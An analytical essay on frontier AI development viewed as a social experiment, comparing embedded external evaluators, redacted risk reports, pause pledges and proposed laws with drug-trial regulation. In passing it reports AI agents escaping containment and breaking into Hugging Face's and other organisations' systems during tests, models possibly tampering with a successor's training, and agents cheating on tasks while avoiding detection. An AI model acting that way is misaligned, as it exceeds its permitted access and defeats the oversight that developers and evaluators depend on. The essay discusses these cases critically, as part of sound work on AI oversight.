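In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October Anthropic gave a METR team broader access, similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators could instead examine the evidence and tell the public what they concluded.

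Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, which is a little generous because bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support and fund such evaluators.

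METR published its first results on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which depended on redacted material.

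*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote in the private version of the same risk report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a figure further from two. This is a modest failure of condition 10, because the subjects weren't told how uncertain the company was.

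Members of parliament, like the public, have been unable to see METR's full assessment. Byrne (2026), who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 4 December after it declined to give him an unredacted copy. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing trade secrets, but pointed out that a committee can read a document in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. Anthropic has already shown the evidence to six people it chose, so it will find it hard to explain why elected representatives can't see it too.

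OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Under the terms it describes, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and take no payment from OpenAI. They may ask for more access, and Transluce can report publicly if OpenAI refuses.

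Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right that people should welcome the voluntary programme and also say plainly that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also quotes a useful protection in Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

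Transluce is allowed to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish its findings about that model. The public will therefore learn least about the models that are furthest ahead of the ones it can use.

### A dropped pledge and a six-week delay

Condition 3 is that the people in charge are able and willing to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell short. The promise was part of a policy that Anthropic calls a voluntary framework and revises often. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. By contrast, a drug company normally needs an ethics committee's approval before it changes the plan of a trial that is under way.

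On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its newest model by six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

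The six-week delay in late 2026 is probably better evidence that Anthropic is willing to pause than its 2023 pledge was, because the pledge cost little when the company had few customers, while the delay cost a good deal. But the delay may do little to reduce the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also chose when to pause and for how long, and the public still can't look up what finding would make it stop for good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy about the speed of research, which might partly answer that question.

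### Containment and the size of each step

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Four Anthropic models also got into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents make it hard to argue that the companies contain risks as far as is reasonably possible. Better containment was clearly possible, since both companies have tightened it.

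Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a safety test of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper argues that some of the worst risks may come from a company's own use of a model before release. For example, a model could tamper with the training of its successor.

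Condition 5 calls for scaling up deliberately. OpenAI did this well in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse before releasing each larger one. Companies now release a new model every few months, and it can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. They often use it internally first. For ordinary harms, this is the kind of cautious experiment in a limited part of society that Popper recommended. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a few thousand engineers are a much better first audience than the public. But an AI that could escape human control doesn't need many users to be dangerous, so internal use may be the critical stage for that risk. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) calls private development inside companies a serious threat to society.

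Drug researchers learned to leave time between steps after a trial in London in March 2006. Doctors gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six had received their doses before the first became ill, and all suffered organ failure but survived. British experts then advised researchers to wait long enough after dosing the first volunteer to see the effects. Anthropic now plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly problems would appear, which nobody knows.

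### Users, children and people who get little

Users have some influence over the companies as customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people complained that it restored the old model for paying users within days. But condition 12 also covers monitoring, evaluating and stopping the experiment, and complaints are a poor way to do those things. Many of the people who protested missed the older model's warmth, which is a reason to listen to them but doesn't show that the model was good for them. People who have never been online lack even this influence because they aren't customers.

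The right to withdraw can exist on paper and still be hard to use. In Issues in Science and Technology, Taylor mentions families who get rent-free housing in return for serving as subjects in a permanent marketing experiment. They may leave whenever they like, but then they have to find somewhere else to live. A chapter of Mollen's thesis examines whether the burden of leaving such homes amounts to a penalty, which research ethics forbids. An employee whose firm has rebuilt her job around an AI model is in a similar position.

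Under Condition 14, companies can treat vulnerable people fairly by leaving them out, protecting them more than others, or making sure they benefit especially. In medicine, researchers usually test a drug on adults before they give it to children. Chatbot companies did roughly the reverse. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company a month earlier. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them that November. These are real protections. Some children also benefit a great deal from chatbots, for instance by getting patient help with homework, but nobody had tested the products on children first.

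The fair distribution of hazards and benefits is harder to judge, because a free chatbot is a considerable benefit to a student in Lagos who can't afford a tutor. Van de Poel notes that technologies can also shift power between groups, which medicines rarely do. An illustrator who loses commissions loses income and also becomes more dependent on companies she cannot influence. The verdict of "unmet" could improve if the benefits spread, since the hazards have already spread as far as they can.

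### How drug companies have to prove their case

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it on animals, then sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the first human trial. Phase 1 typically involves a few dozen volunteers and is mainly meant to detect serious side effects. Phase 2 may involve a few hundred patients, and phase 3 up to several thousand. An ethics committee has to approve every trial. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

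Large trials also have an independent committee that reviews results as they come in. In December 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to improve cholesterol levels, on about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. The committee found that 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the control group, and Pfizer ended the trial at once. No doctor could have spotted this by watching her own patients, since some high-risk patients die anyway. AI companies have no control group and no stopping rule agreed in advance. The closest equivalent to a monitoring committee is perhaps the OpenAI Foundation board committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

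The biggest difference is who bears the burden of proof. The United States arrived at its present rule for drugs in two steps. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, killing more than a hundred people, many of them children. Congress then required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market only by repeatedly sending the application back as incomplete. In other countries, the drug caused thousands of babies to be born with deformed limbs. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it.

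Häggström wants AI developers to bear the same burden and show before release that the risk is small. American law doesn't currently require them to show anything of the kind. All three main bills in Congress include a power to block dangerous models, which would resemble the 1938 law. The approval rule in Schiff's bill is closer to the 1962 law.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug harms people who take it, so a bad phase 1 trial hurts a few dozen volunteers at most, whereas a bad training run might endanger everyone. A drug also stays the same for the ten years or so it takes to test, while an AI model is out of date within months. A ten-year trial would give regulators results about a model nobody used any more.

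### Ethics committees and staged approval

Calo proposed in 2013 that companies set up small review boards for experiments on their own customers. Since 2020, Stanford has gone further with AI research that it funds. Applicants for certain grants must describe what their project might do to society and how they would reduce the harm, and they get no money until a panel is satisfied. This fills a gap in the Common Rule, which directs ethics committees to disregard such long-range effects. The review works because the panel controls the money, whereas a panel at OpenAI or Google could have the same expertise but no power.

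Other proposals give the power to government. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in 2017 for an "FDA for algorithms" that would have to approve the most dangerous ones before anyone could use them. European governments favour regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision. Taylor doubts that this can work for generative AI, because companies are already building it into software that people can hardly avoid, and it isn't clear where the sandbox ends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is a kind of staged approval, but unlike most such proposals, it covers development as well as release.

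Large companies can pay for approval more easily than small ones. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every chatbot, but a weaker one to requiring it for frontier AI, because companies that can afford the computers needed to build it can also afford the review.

Delay can lead to deaths. In the 1970s, American patients waited years longer than British patients for some heart drugs, and critics blamed the 1962 law on drug approval. If AI helps cure diseases, slow approval of AI will harm patients in the same way. The acceptable delay depends on how much risk it removes, and the FDA moves much faster on drugs for dying patients.

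The third worry is capture, which happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's work on new drugs. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term "regulatory capture" to Amodei's plan, meaning that the big companies would write rules to suit themselves. He may be right about the motive, but the risk of capture is a reason to keep companies away from their examiners' budgets and reports. The present system, in which the companies choose their evaluators and redact the results, is more exposed to capture than most agencies are.

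### The developers' case for going on gradually

Amodei adds to OpenAI's argument for releasing models gradually by saying that the risk isn't fixed. In his view, it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. Since many others can also build powerful AI, he thinks how to build it matters as much as whether to build it.

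The events of 2026 support this up to a point. The Hugging Face incident alarmed people in July. By the end of November, Altman had promised access to outsiders, Anthropic had given METR access and delayed a training run, and companies had pledged, in an accord signed at the White House, to work with independent evaluators. That looks very much like the adaptation van de Poel asks for.

But the incident happened during development, and nobody had to release a model to the public to learn from it. It is therefore a stronger argument for careful testing and prompt disclosure than for early release. Gradual release is easier to defend for ordinary harms, such as flattery or cheating in exams, which companies do discover by watching large numbers of users.

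Amodei's point about dice also proves less than it seems to. A skilled driver is more likely than a clumsy one to clear the gap in the bridge, but the passengers would still want to know the odds, and Amodei's own estimate would do little to reassure them.

### What nobody can learn by trial and error

Van de Poel's warning that thrilling scenarios distract people still partly applies to AI, although an AI catastrophe is harder to dismiss than grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the planet. All four of OpenAI's assessors will study whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, but none of their projects is about children or about who gains and who loses from AI.

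His own method has the opposite problem, because trial and error can show that a risk is small only after enough trials. When none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If no one in a trial of 3,000 people has the side effect, they can therefore be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. If AI companies release 35 models without a catastrophe, and we treat the releases as independent trials with the same risk, we can conclude only that the risk per release is below about 8%. Showing by experience alone that the risk is below Price's limit of one in 10 million would take around 30 million safe releases. Even that record would be suspect, because people can count only the releases they have survived.

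A defender can answer that people learn from near misses too. Airlines rarely crash, partly because they have investigated hundreds of minor faults. This is the best reason to think gradual development can work even for catastrophic risks, but it depends on small failures being visible and resembling the large one. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that in recent incidents agents tried to avoid detection while they cheated on their tasks, which mechanical faults don't do. If more capable models get better at concealment, investigators might find fewer near misses as the danger grows, and could easily mistake that for progress.

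Neither condition 16 nor condition 4 settles whether the sixteen conditions forbid frontier AI. Extinction can't be reversed, and nobody would be left to compensate. If condition 16 therefore rules out anything with the slightest chance of ending humanity, it also rules out the Large Hadron Collider. If it only requires companies to pay for irreversible harm after it happens, it places no constraint on a company whose product kills everyone. A company would comply with condition 4 if it had done everything reasonable to contain a model, even if a 10% chance of killing everyone remained.

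Van de Poel had good reason to soften the Nuremberg Code's rule against experiments that are expected to kill someone, because almost any new technology might do so in ways nobody foresees. But the softened rule doesn't distinguish between a fatal car crash and the end of humanity. He also lets strong enough moral reasons override any of his conditions, so a company could argue that curing cancer justifies its failure to meet some of them.

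He says that the conditions are open to revision, and the obvious revision is to add a stricter seventeenth. Before training or using a model that might cause a catastrophe nobody could survive, a company would have to show people who don't profit from the model that the risk is below some agreed limit. It would need evidence other than the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet. The physicists at CERN could do that with evidence from cosmic rays. The closest anyone has come for frontier AI is METR's judgement that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. That judgement concerned one company and one kind of risk, and "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.
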